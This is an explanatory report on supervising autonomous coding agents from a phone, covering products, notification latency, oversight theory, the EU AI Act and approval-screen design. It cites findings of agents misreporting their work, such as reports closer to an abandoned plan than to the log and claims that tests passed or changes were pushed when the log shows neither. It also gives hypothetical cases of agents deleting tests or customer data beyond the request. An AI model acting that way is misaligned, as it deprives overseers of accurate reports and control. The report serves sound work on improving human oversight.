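# Monitoring autonomous AI agents from a phone: what real-time oversight requires and where it fails

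## How a person supervises agents from a phone

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. It uses the result of each step to choose the next, until it finishes or gets stuck. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide an agent into an AI model and the software around it, which consists of a memory, a set of tools and a loop that runs the model repeatedly. They say a system shows agency when it pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, acts without a human intermediary and adapts to unforeseen situations.

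The main phone products of 2026 serve agents that write software. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, edits two of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. A session is the whole run, including its history and current state. An action is each use of a tool within the session, such as running the tests or deleting a folder. The developer can have the software hold back actions that could do damage. It then shows an approval request, a prompt with the proposed command, and waits until a person allows or refuses it. The operator is the person responsible for watching the agent and answering its requests.

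*Mastering Codex Remote for engineering* (Ricouard, 2026), a guide to the phone controls of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that the agent can request approval for commands, file changes, network access and connected tools, and that an approval may apply once, for the current chat or more broadly. A single tap can therefore allow later actions that the operator never sees.

People supervise agents from a phone because agents can run for a long time and then need an answer when the person is away from their desk. Sessions last from minutes to hours, though the evidence for the upper end is anecdotal. The developer who released *Antimatter*, an open-source phone companion for Google's coding tool Antigravity, wrote that Antigravity's agents can run for hours while users are stuck at a desk to watch progress, answer questions, approve edits and cancel runs that go wrong. An agent that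 needs an answer sits idle until it gets one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a permission prompt open until the operator responds, so a request that arrives at the start of an hour-long lunch can delay the work by an hour.

Running several agents at once makes it even harder to leave the desk. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes a developer who had one agent restructuring a module, another debugging tests and a third sketching a new feature, and who could no longer follow any of them after stepping away from the laptop. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) argues that short check-ins can keep a task moving or prevent rework. Ricouard adds that many code reviews wait on only one or two decisions. These are companies' arguments for their own products, and none includes a measurement of the idle time saved.

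### Where the agent runs

The agent runs on the operator's own computer or on a company's servers, not on the phone. Where it runs affects what can go wrong and what keeps working when the operator walks away.

Anthropic's Remote Control is an example of the local arrangement, in which the phone connects to a session running on a computer at home or in the office. The operator starts Claude Code at the desk, scans a QR code and then sees the conversation on the phone as it happens. The agent can still use the computer's files, tools and project settings. The computer sends requests out to Anthropic's servers and accepts no incoming connections. The servers pass messages between the phone and the session, and store a transcript to keep the two in sync. How such a connection works determines how out of date the phone's screen may be.

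The weak point is the computer, which has to stay on with the program running. Claude Code reconnects by itself after the computer sleeps or the network fails briefly. But when one process serves several sessions, it exits after roughly ten minutes without a network, according to Anthropic. GitHub's local sessions also need the computer to stay on, and GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) recommends a command that helps keep it awake during longer runs.

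In the cloud arrangement, the agent runs on rented servers and keeps working when the operator's laptop is closed. The operator picks a repository (a project's stored code and its history), describes the task and puts the phone away. Anthropic runs such sessions on its own infrastructure by default. GitHub (2026) lets phone users ask the cloud version of its agent Copilot to research a codebase, draw up a plan and change code on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version. The operator can read the changes on the phone and request more before opening a pull request, the formal proposal to merge them.

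A local agent's mistake can damage the operator's own files, for example by deleting the wrong folder from their disk. If a cloud agent confined to a branch makes a mistake, the result is a bad proposal that the operator can reject. That protection lasts only as long as the agent has no credentials for live systems, and either kind of agent may have them.

### The products of 2026

The Claude app can connect to both kinds of session. It also offers a third route, Dispatch, which lets the operator message a task to the desktop app on a computer at home. The phone app does not let the operator select the mode that bypasses permissions.

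GitHub Mobile likewise covers cloud sessions and sessions on the user's machine. Since May 2026, users have been able to watch a local Copilot session, redirect or stop it, answer its questions, and approve or deny its requests. GitHub (2026) offered self-updating lock-screen notifications in February for cloud sessions only, then extended them in July to remote sessions that start in the terminal or a code editor (GitHub, 2026).

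OpenAI released a preview of Codex in the ChatGPT mobile app on 14 May 2026. At the time, OpenAI said more than 4 million people used Codex each week across all devices. Ricouard calls the phone a "control plane", an engineering term for the part of a system that directs work done elsewhere. The code stays on a Mac, a Windows machine or another connected host.

Google's Antigravity gives users remote access to their agent sessions through a browser, with no dedicated app to install. Product Compass' *Antigravity Remote Control* describes the feature, which has been available since 21 August 2026 and covers sessions in Antigravity's desktop app and command-line tool. Google's Antigravity account announced that users can access active sessions from any supported browser or mobile device, in a post reproduced by the technology site KOCPC. Users who want notifications add the web page to their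 phone's home screen. Google's *Building the agentic future* (2026) presents the AI Studio app, which also uses the Antigravity agent but is meant for turning an idea into a working prototype on the go.

Happy is an independent, open-source phone and web client for Claude Code and Codex, written by engineers who wanted to check on their side projects over lunch. The user starts the agent through Happy's program on the computer. When the user takes over from the phone, Happy restarts the session in remote mode, and pressing a key on the computer switches control back. Happy sends a notification when the agent needs permission or runs into an error, and it encrypts the traffic end to end.

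### From an event to an answer that takes effect

Remote supervision follows the same seven-stage loop in every product. Each stage after the first adds delay and can fail.

1. An event occurs. The agent finishes, hits an error, asks a question or starts on something that the operator would object to.
2. Software detects the event and classes it as worth reporting. Claude Code has two switches for this: one sends a notification when permission or an answer is needed, the other when the model itself judges that the operator should know. A harmful step that requires no permission, and that the model takes for routine, may set off neither.
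3. A delivery service carries the message to the phone. Anthropic warns that the iPhone's Focus modes can suppress or delay notifications and that aggressive battery saving on Android can hold them up.
4. The operator notices. The phone may be in a coat pocket, or face down in a meeting.
5. The operator understands what has happened and what the agent wants. Ricouard, who is enthusiastic about phone supervision, concedes that a phone does not replace a large monitor for deep reading of code.
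6. The operator answers, if the phone allows it. Claude Code shows one consent prompt, about paid usage credits, only on the machine where the session runs. If nobody at a terminal there answers before the prompt closes, the agent's turn ends without sending the request.
7. The answer takes effect. In Codex a follow-up message can either steer the work in progress or queue behind it. An operator who queues "leave the database alone" has sent a correct instruction that the agent will receive after it has finished its current turn.

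The total delay is the sum of the six steps that follow the event:

$$T = t_{detect} + t_{deliver} + t_{notice} + t_{understand} + t_{answer} + t_{effect}$$

The effect of a long *T* depends on whether the agent is waiting. An approval request pauses the action, so a slow answer only delays the agent. When an alert reports an action already under way, the agent keeps acting while the message travels and the operator reads it. The loop then helps only if *T* is shorter than the intervention window, the time between the first sign of a harmful course and irreversible harm.

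Reliability also falls with each step in the chain. If each of the six steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole loop works about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). If each step works 99% of the time, the loop works about 94% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, and real failures are often linked. For example, an operator on a plane misses every message for hours.

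### One operator and twenty agents

If one operator supervises 20 agents that each take 100 actions an hour, the agents together take 2,000 actions an hour. At five seconds per action, the operator would need about 2.8 hours to read everything the agents do in one hour.

At five seconds per action, an operator who reads without a break gets through 720 of the 2,000 actions the agents take in an hour, leaving 1,280 unread. To keep up, the operator would have to read each action in 1.8 seconds. The five-second figure is a guess. It is more than enough time to read a command that lists the files in a folder, but far too little to read a change that runs across 300 lines of code.

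At this pace, an agent that triggers an alert takes about three more actions before the operator responds if the response takes two minutes, and 50 if the operator is in a half-hour meeting.

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about starting from the AI's strengths and weaknesses and looking for points it had awarded unjustly. The workshops were small, concerned exam papers and recorded what participants thought of their own methods, so they provide little evidence about error rates. They do suggest that conscientious people start by trying to read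 everything, even when they don't have time.

Someone or something therefore has to choose what the operator sees. If one action in a hundred required approval, the 20 agents would produce 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes, which seems manageable. Nobody would look at the other 1,980 actions as they happened, so safety would depend heavily on the rule that selects which actions need approval. The operator may also check requests less carefully as harmless ones accumulate, an effect known as approval fatigue. The number of agents that one person can keep working acceptably, known as the fan-out, may be well below 20.

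### When oversight counts as effective

An operator with a phone may still be unable to prevent anything. Richard and colleagues warn that in military systems, an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight, because opaque and changing agents make it harder for the operator to understand what is happening and leave less time to intervene. They leave the problem to later research because gathering evidence on it requires experiments with human subjects.

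In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person is effective in the role if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Watching alone does not provide it, and neither does what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does not work. A real option still counts even if the person would rather not use it, like halting a whole production line. If the chance to override lasts only a split second, the person may have no causal power at all. A stop command sent from a phone comes close to a pseudo-option if it arrives after the agent has sent the email.

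Epistemic access means that operators have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need to know roughly what the agent is doing, what the risks are, which interventions are available and what each would lead to, but their knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Sterz and colleagues write that time pressure also threatens this condition and that a good preselection of what to review helps. The operator with 20 agents has to make that selection.

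Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow it through. It fails when someone is exhausted or drunk, and it can also fail because of the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An operator who answers requests between other obligations has a related problem with attention.

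A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests appropriate weight. This can be hard for a developer with a deadline, who both oversees the agent and wants its work finished. Sterz and colleagues describe this kind of role conflict in hiring, where a manager has to guard against unfairness and also recruit the best candidates.

On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness is responsibility plus fitting intentions. An operator who approves a command without any means of judging it is therefore neither an effective overseer nor a fair target for blame. People in that position seem to feel something similar. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than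 participants who had one. How they felt may not reflect how well they would have prevented the crash.

Sterz and colleagues set no threshold for "sufficient" or "fitting". They defend this vagueness as deliberate, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and control, and because effectiveness comes in degrees. That is reasonable for a general definition, but the thresholds for phone supervision have to come from measuring how many seconds it takes to stop an agent and how many bad requests people catch.

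European law covers much of the same ground. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose current wording appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The people in charge must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to

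- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

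Sterz and colleagues, working from the near-final text of 2024, match the points on understanding and interpretation to epistemic access, and the points on overriding and stopping to causal power and self-control. They find little counterpart to fitting intentions, because the law regulates conduct, not motives. They also criticise the list as a loose collection that puts a concrete stop button next to a vague duty to enable understanding. The wording about a safe state adds to the stop button requirement, because an agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave the data in two incomplete pieces.

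Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, and stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, but one that fixes bugs in a web shop ordinarily would not. The article does not bind anyone yet. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules were due to start, and moved their start to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products.

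## What the screen has to show

When an operator picks up the phone after twenty minutes, the screen has to show which agents need attention, what each agent is doing, what it has changed, what it will do next, whether the operator can undo its actions, and how old the information is. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have sufficient knowledge of the situation, and for someone monitoring several agents on a small screen, this information is most of that knowledge.

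Psychologists and engineers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, or knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the concept in research on pilots, divides it into three levels. At the first, perception, the operator has noticed that the tests failed. At the second, comprehension, the operator understands that they failed because the agent deleted a file they depend on. At the third, projection, the operator expects the agent to get rid of the failure by deleting the tests too. Only an operator who reaches this third level can step in before the agent deletes them.

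| Question | Level | What the screen needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents need me? | Perception | A list with the waiting and troubled agents at the top |
| What is each one doing? | Perception, comprehension | The current step and the task it serves |
| What has it changed? | Perception, comprehension | Changed files, plus effects elsewhere, such as emails and database records |
| What will it do next? | Projection | The pending command and the remaining plan |
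| Can I undo it? | Projection | Whether a backup or an earlier version exists |
| How old is this? | All three | The time of the last contact with the agent |

Staleness, the time since the state on the screen was true, affects every other answer. After a dropped connection or a delayed update, the screen may still show "editing three files" at 14:15 when that was correct at 14:02 but no longer is. When a browser or the desktop app loses contact with a Remote Control session, it shows a message such as "Remote Control disconnected". Anthropic warns that operators cannot tell from this message whether the agent is still working on the computer. A screen that keeps the last known state and its time ("editing three files, as of 14:02") gives them more information.

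The phone can also show the wrong conversation. According to Anthropic, if someone at the computer switches the terminal to another conversation, the phone doesn't receive that conversation's title or earlier history, but new messages from the phone go there. An operator could read about one task and send instructions to another.

### Sorting the agents

With 20 agents, the first screen has to be a list, and its order determines which agents the operator sees without scrolling. In July 2026 GitHub added an option to its phone app to show sessions needing attention first, along with filters for status, repository, type and agent. Sorting by most recent activity can push those sessions down the list, because an agent that has waited an hour for an answer has no recent activity.

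To sort agents by need, the software has to detect which ones need a person's attention. GitHub Mobile's lock-screen notifications for remote sessions of Copilot's command-line tool have four states: in progress, waiting for user input, idle and finished. "Waiting for user input" lets the user answer the first of the six questions, but only for agents that have stopped to ask. Each of the other states can apply to an agent that is doing well or one that has gone wrong. An agent in progress may be one step from a good result or may have run the same failing test forty times, an idle agent may have nothing left to do or may have given up, and a finished agent may have fixed the bug or deleted the feature that contained it.

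None of the four states indicates whether the work is going well. Cloud sessions have a different set: in progress, completed, failed and cancelled. "Failed" comes closest to an assessment of the work, but a session can fail harmlessly or complete after doing the wrong thing. An operator who reads only the labels stays at the level of perception, but they are a useful starting point, since tapping the notification for a command-line session opens its log.

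Software could add signs of trouble that don't depend on the agent's own assessment, such as repeated failures of the same command, the time since the last completed step, or changes outside the task's folder. Developers already rely on rough signs like these. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All used coding agents professionally, 12 of them daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

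The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Some noticed trouble indirectly, when a run was unusually long or took an unusual number of conversation turns. One found that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent began doing things he had not asked for. Another said that redirecting an agent mid-task did not get it back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

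Dhanorkar and colleagues caution that their participants gave agents relatively small tasks. On production software, a run typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, though a few participants described runs of 15 to 25 minutes. They suspect that nobody watched the agents because the runs were so short. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who leave an agent alone for an afternoon. Run time is also a poorer warning sign when tasks are long. A 40-minute run is alarming when most runs take a minute, but not when most take an hour, so the list should show the elapsed time beside the usual time for similar tasks.

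### Highlighting what the operator does not know

A list can also highlight particular items, and research on drone monitoring suggests a subtler rule than highlighting everything critical. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) simulated an operator watching four delivery drones on a dashboard. Each drone had eight values, such as battery level and whether its rotor worked, so there were 32 to follow. The study chose what to highlight using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score.

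The score penalises what the operator gets wrong about the drones, and also penalises every highlight:

$$R = -\sum_{d,\alpha} w(\alpha)\,\lvert s_{att}(d,\alpha) - s_{usr}(d,\alpha)\rvert - H n$$

For each drone *d* and each attribute *α*, *s*<sub>att</sub> is the true value and *s*<sub>usr</sub> is the value the operator believes it has. The weight *w* reflects how much the attribute matters, *n* is the number of highlights on the screen and *H* is the penalty for each one. The researchers gave the rotor a weight of 100, the distance to the destination a weight of 1 and each highlight a penalty of 500. Each time step in which the operator does not know that a rotor has failed therefore adds 100 points to the penalty. Highlighting the rotor for one step is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about five such steps.

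Under this rule, a dangerous wind speed needs no highlight once the operator has seen it. In one simulated episode, the program highlighted a rotor that had just recovered. It removed the highlight after the simulated operator had looked at the rotor and the wind speed, although the wind was still dangerous. The results are preliminary. Klößner and colleagues used a model of human gaze instead of real people, and the program sometimes showed no highlight when one would probably have helped.

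For a list of agents, the same idea would mean emphasising what has changed since the operator last looked. A new error would be more prominent than one the operator read ten minutes ago and decided to ignore. A phone can partly support this by recording which sessions the operator has opened, though opening a session doesn't prove that the operator understood it.

### Summaries and logs

After choosing an agent from the list, the operator needs a short account of its work. The agent usually writes this account itself, as a plan before it starts and a report when it finishes. Several developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as an accurate account of the work. One said he looked at the plan and the end result and did not care what the agent did in between. This habit suits a phone because a plan may fit on one screen.

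The risk is that the agent departs from its plan and the report hides it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) tested this on a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 actions. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The paper compared each plan and final report with the log, which the software around the agent records as the actions happen.

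They first measured omission, the share of logged actions that the report leaves out:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions that some claim in the report refers to}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

Average omission was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this is due to brevity. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, and a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. A language model asked to reconstruct the log from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Brevity explains much of this result too, because a reader who correctly inferred four of the 59 actions, and nothing else, would score only about 0.13.

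The relation between the report and the plan is more troubling. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. To see whether a report more closely resembled the plan or the log, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated the share of the report's steps that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

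Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the figure rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The report tended to match the log when the agent followed its plan, but to describe something closer to the plan when the agent departed from it. An operator who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they agree even when the agent has done something else.

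The measure is coarse, since most reports contain only a few claims, and it does not show that agents intend to mislead. Departing from a plan isn't a fault in itself. Developers were no more likely to later change or remove the agent's code after sessions with larger departures. The screen can mark which planned steps have no matching action and which actions were never in the plan, and leave the judgement to the operator.

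An agent's claims about its results need a different check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a case in which an agent reported "All tests pass", although the log contained only searches through test files and no test run. In another case, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. It is unclear how often this happens, because the language model they used to check claims agreed poorly with their own reading of the logs and usually erred in the agent's favour.

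Such claims matter because developers rely on them. Participants interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but that requires at least that somebody ran the tests. A summary could link "all tests pass" to the test run and its time, or display "no test run found".

Operators also need to know whether the agent wrote the list of steps they are reading. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. During one pizza order, a participant read on the screen that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. A log of tool calls and their results is better evidence than the agent's description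 of its steps, and the cart itself is better evidence than the log.

The first study tested the usual display, a list of steps with summaries in between. Participants found it long and repetitive and still missed errors. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

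The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the percentages support only a rough ranking. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A compact phone summary that lists sensible-sounding steps can lead users to make the same mistake.

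For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the detailed steps and screenshots, and compared this display with the older one. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one (guessing would give 50%). They took an average of 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one, but the sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance. When they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the old one (3.6).

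The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had filled in the ticks from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a tick. A tick is trustworthy only if something other than the agent has checked the requirement.

### Reading the evidence on a small screen

Below the summary, the screen has to show the evidence: the log, the exact commands and the diff, which shows line by line what the agent added to and removed from files. Phones can show all of it. GitHub Mobile has displayed full session logs in the app since April 2026. Ricouard describes how a Codex user can start from a summary of changed files, open the diff and then open a whole source file if the diff lacks context. Long lines can wrap, and the user can attach a comment to a line and send it to the agent.

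The difficulty is how little code fits on a phone screen. Suppose a phone shows 25 readable rows, a monitor shows 60, and half the lines in a 300-line change are too wide for the phone. If each of those wraps onto a second row, the change takes up 450 rows, or 18 phone screens, compared with five screens on the monitor. These row counts are guesses, but the problem doesn't depend on them. A reviewer checking whether line 280 contradicts line 12 has to remember line 12 while scrolling.

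The summary fits on a phone but may not match what the agent did, and the accurate log is too long to read there. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for an overview from which they could open the details. On a phone, each item in the overview has to link to the exact details it describes. Tapping "fixed the login error" should open the six lines that fixed it, not the top of a 300-line diff.

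Ricouard follows his own advice to settle one or two blocking decisions on the phone and leave deep reading for a large monitor. He inspects the diff, leaves two comments, lets Codex address them and then reviews the smaller diff that results. The advice is sensible when the unresolved questions concern a few lines. But the reviewer must already know what those questions are, and a serious error may be in a file they haven't opened.

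Neither source can show how many more errors people miss on a phone, because Ricouard gives no measurements and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the layout of the display but not the size of the screen. But participants in the third Microsoft study misjudged about a quarter of the answers, even though they spent nearly four minutes on each and could see the agent's steps and screenshots. Someone who looks at a phone for ten seconds is unlikely to do better.

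A diff can also be incomplete. On a branch with new commits (saved changes), the diff that Claude Code sends to a connected phone shows everything since the branch split from the main version. On the main version itself, it shows only uncommitted changes, according to Anthropic. An agent that commits straight to the main version can therefore leave the operator with an empty diff. A diff of project files also won't show an email that the agent sent or a customer record that it deleted.

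### An approval card for a database change

Approval requests are the hardest thing to show on a small screen, because the operator has to decide from a few lines whether to allow an action. In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to remove the "backup phone" field from a web shop's profile page. The agent removes it, finds that the database still stores the numbers, and prepares a migration (a scripted change to the database's structure) to delete them.

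| | Poor card | Good card |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Run the database migration to finish the clean-up" | `npm run migrate`, which will execute `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN backup_phone` |
| Target | | The live database; 31,904 customers have a number in this column |
| Can I undo it? | | Partly. The last backup is from 02:00 and lacks any number entered since |
| Your request | | "Remove the backup phone field from the profile page" |
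| If you refuse | | The field stays off the page, the numbers stay in the database and the agent finishes |
| Choices | Allow, refuse | Allow once, refuse, suggest something else |

The poor card is accurate, and an operator in a supermarket queue would probably approve it. The operator has to see the statement that deletes a column of customer data. Adding the exact command, `npm run migrate`, would not be enough, because it only starts the script that contains the statement. The operator also has to see the target, because the same statement is harmless on a test copy.

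The developer can then see that their request, in their own words, was about a web page, but the agent is about to delete data. The card should also show what happens if the developer refuses, because people feel pressure to say yes when an agent is waiting. Here refusing does no harm, and the developer can deal with the old numbers at a desk.

A third choice besides accepting or rejecting helps when the agent has the right aim but the wrong method. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for permission. Ricouard advises users to deny an unclear request, or approve it only once, and to ask Codex for an explanation or a safer approach. He also uses a side chat, a separate conversation linked to the main one, to ask what he should verify before approving a command.

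Software can fill in some of the card without relying on the agent. It can copy the command and the developer's request word for word, read the target from the connection settings and count the affected customers. It is harder to establish whether the operator can undo the action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched their logs for known irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and found 1,148, or about one in every 310 actions. That is rare enough to show a detailed card each time. But such a search would miss `npm run migrate`, because the dangerous commands are in another file.

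The agent could fill the gap with its own assessment, but the operator would then be relying on the agent to judge its own request. The card should therefore show what the software copied from records separately from what the agent wrote. If nobody has established whether a backup exists, the backup line should read "unknown", which is reason enough to refuse until the operator can check.

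## How updates reach the phone and how old they are

An approval card can be out of date by the time the operator reads it, because a colleague at the desk may have already answered the request or the agent's computer may have gone offline. Messages cross at least two links, from the agent's computer to a company's server and from that server to the phone, and either link can delay them.

An app can get updates from the server by polling, long polling, streaming or push notification. Most products need a combination, because only push still works after the phone has suspended the app.

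### Polling

A polling app requests the current state at fixed intervals. Once a minute, say, it sends a request and receives an answer such as "running tests". Nothing reaches the phone between requests. An event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the polling interval *p*, so polling adds this much to the network's own delay:

$$\text{mean added delay} = \frac{p}{2}, \qquad \text{worst added delay} = p$$

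A brief state can also come and go between two requests. If it lasts for a time *d*, shorter than *p*, and each answer contains only a snapshot of the present, then

$$P(\text{missed}) = 1 - \frac{d}{p}$$

If an agent connects to the live database by mistake and switches back to the test copy 15 seconds later, an app that polls only the agent's current state once a minute will miss the mistake three times in four. If the server keeps a log, each poll can return everything that happened since the last one, and the operator learns about the mistake up to a minute late.

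Shorter intervals cost more requests. For 20 agents that the app polls separately, the figures are:

| Interval | Requests a day | Mean added delay | Chance of missing a 15-second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 345,600 | 2.5 s | 0% |
| 30 s | 57,600 | 15 s | 50% |
| 60 s | 28,800 | 30 s | 75% |

Checking all 20 agents with one request would cut these totals by a factor of 20, to 17,280 requests a day at the five-second interval. This would help the server more than the phone. A phone's mobile radio stays on for some seconds after each exchange in case more data follows, so a request every five seconds may keep the radio on continuously.

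Ferguson and Kleinrock (2023), in *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information*, study the tradeoff between acting on stale information and paying for updates. In a simple version, each request costs *c*, and each second of age costs *s* for every second that it lasts. The total cost per second is *c/p* + *sp*/2, which is lowest at

$$p^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{s}}$$

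The polling rate should rise with the square root of the harm that stale information can cause, so an agent whose stale state is 100 times as harmful should be polled only ten times as often. For example, an app could poll every six seconds for an agent that is changing a live database and once a minute for one that is reading documentation.

### Long polling and streaming

In long polling, the app sends a request and the server waits to answer until it has an update. When an agent needs approval, the server answers immediately and the app sends a new request. If there is no update for, say, 30 seconds, the server sends an empty answer, because network equipment tends to cut idle connections. At that interval, the app sends 2,880 requests a day for an agent with no updates. The delay is roughly the time a message takes to cross the network, but the server has to save any updates that arrive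 between one request and the next.

Streaming keeps one connection open for many messages, and it has two common standards. Server-sent events work like a web page that never finishes loading, with the server adding a few lines for each event. They travel only from server to phone, so the operator's answer needs a separate request. WebSockets carry messages in both directions, so the operator can send an instruction to stop over the same connection that brings the log.

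If a connection drops while a server is sending numbered or otherwise identified server-sent events, the browser sends back the last identifier it received when it reconnects, so the server can resume from there. The WebSocket standard has no such feature, so developers have to build their own.

Both kinds of stream are about as fast as long polling and avoid its repeated requests, but the server has to keep a connection open for every viewer. The app also has to keep running to receive anything, which phones allow only while someone is using the app.

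### What push notifications can and cannot deliver

iOS and Android generally stop the supervision app's code soon after the operator locks the phone or switches to another app, so its polling timer stops and its stream closes. They do this mostly to save battery, because the phone's radio would hardly ever be idle if 50 apps each kept a connection open. Instead, the operating system maintains one shared connection to Apple's or Google's delivery service, which carries messages for all the apps.

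A push notification takes five steps:

1. The app registers for notifications and receives a token, which identifies this app on this phone.
2. The app sends the token to its company's server.
3. When an agent needs an answer, the server sends a message and the token to Apple or Google.
4. The delivery service passes the message to the phone, or stores it while the phone is offline.
5. The phone displays the message, or wakes the app briefly to process it.

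Tokens go out of date. When Claude Code has no valid token, its settings show "No mobile registered", and the operator has to open the phone app to refresh it. Firebase's *Understanding FCM Message Delivery on Android* (2024), a guide to Google's delivery service, estimates that apps that manage their tokens badly are likely to lose 15% of their messages to inactive devices.

Apple's *Sending notification requests to APNs* calls the company's delivery service "best-effort". The service may reorder notifications, so "task finished" can arrive before the approval request that preceded it. It may also throttle notifications and, in some cases, never deliver them. The sender sets the priority to 10 for immediate delivery, 5 to take the phone's power into account, or 1 to avoid waking the phone. Notifications sent at priority 5 or 1 may arrive in bursts. Apple recommends 10 for anything that needs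 immediate action, which would include an approval request, and 5 for other alerts.

While a phone is offline, Apple stores only one notification per app, usually the latest. If six agents request approval during a flight, the operator may land and see a notification about only one of them. The other five requests show up only when the operator opens the app. The sender can put the total in every notification ("6 agents are waiting") so that the one delivered shows how many agents need approval.

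The sender can also set an expiry date, but Apple doesn't guarantee to honor it, so a notification may arrive after someone has answered the request at the desk. When the user taps the notification, the app should load the current state before showing any button that approves an action.

Firebase's *Set and manage Android message priority* describes two priorities for messages sent through Google's service. Normal messages may wait while the phone is in Doze, a power-saving mode for phones left idle with the screen off, but high-priority messages can wake the phone. If an app sends high-priority messages that don't lead to visible notifications, Google may demote its later ones to normal, based on seven days of behaviour on that phone. A developer who uses high priority to refresh the list of agents silently may therefore delay approval requests. Firebase's *Life of a message* (2019) warns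 that Android may delay even correctly labelled high-priority messages once an app has used up its quota for waking the phone.

Storage is also limited on Android, where Google holds up to 100 ordinary messages for an offline phone. At the limit, Google discards all of them. Once the phone reconnects, Google notifies the app, which can then fetch everything from its own server. The 20 agents in the earlier example, which together send 20 approval requests an hour, would reach the limit in five hours.

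Developers can mark messages as collapsible, so that a newer one replaces an undelivered older one with the same label. According to Firebase's *Non-collapsible and collapsible messages*, Google stores at most four such messages per phone, each under a different label, so 20 agents cannot each have their own label. A single label would work for a message that gives the total across all agents.

Silent pushes, which wake an app without showing anything, can't be relied on to keep the list of agents current in the background. Apple's *Pushing background updates to your app* tells developers not to send more than two or three an hour and doesn't guarantee delivery. Even if three arrived every hour at equal intervals, the stored list would be ten minutes old on average. *Push on iOS*, from the developers of the chat app Monal, says each push gives the app 30 seconds to run. An app therefore has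 to fetch the current state whenever the operator opens it, and should mark the stored list as old until the new one arrives.

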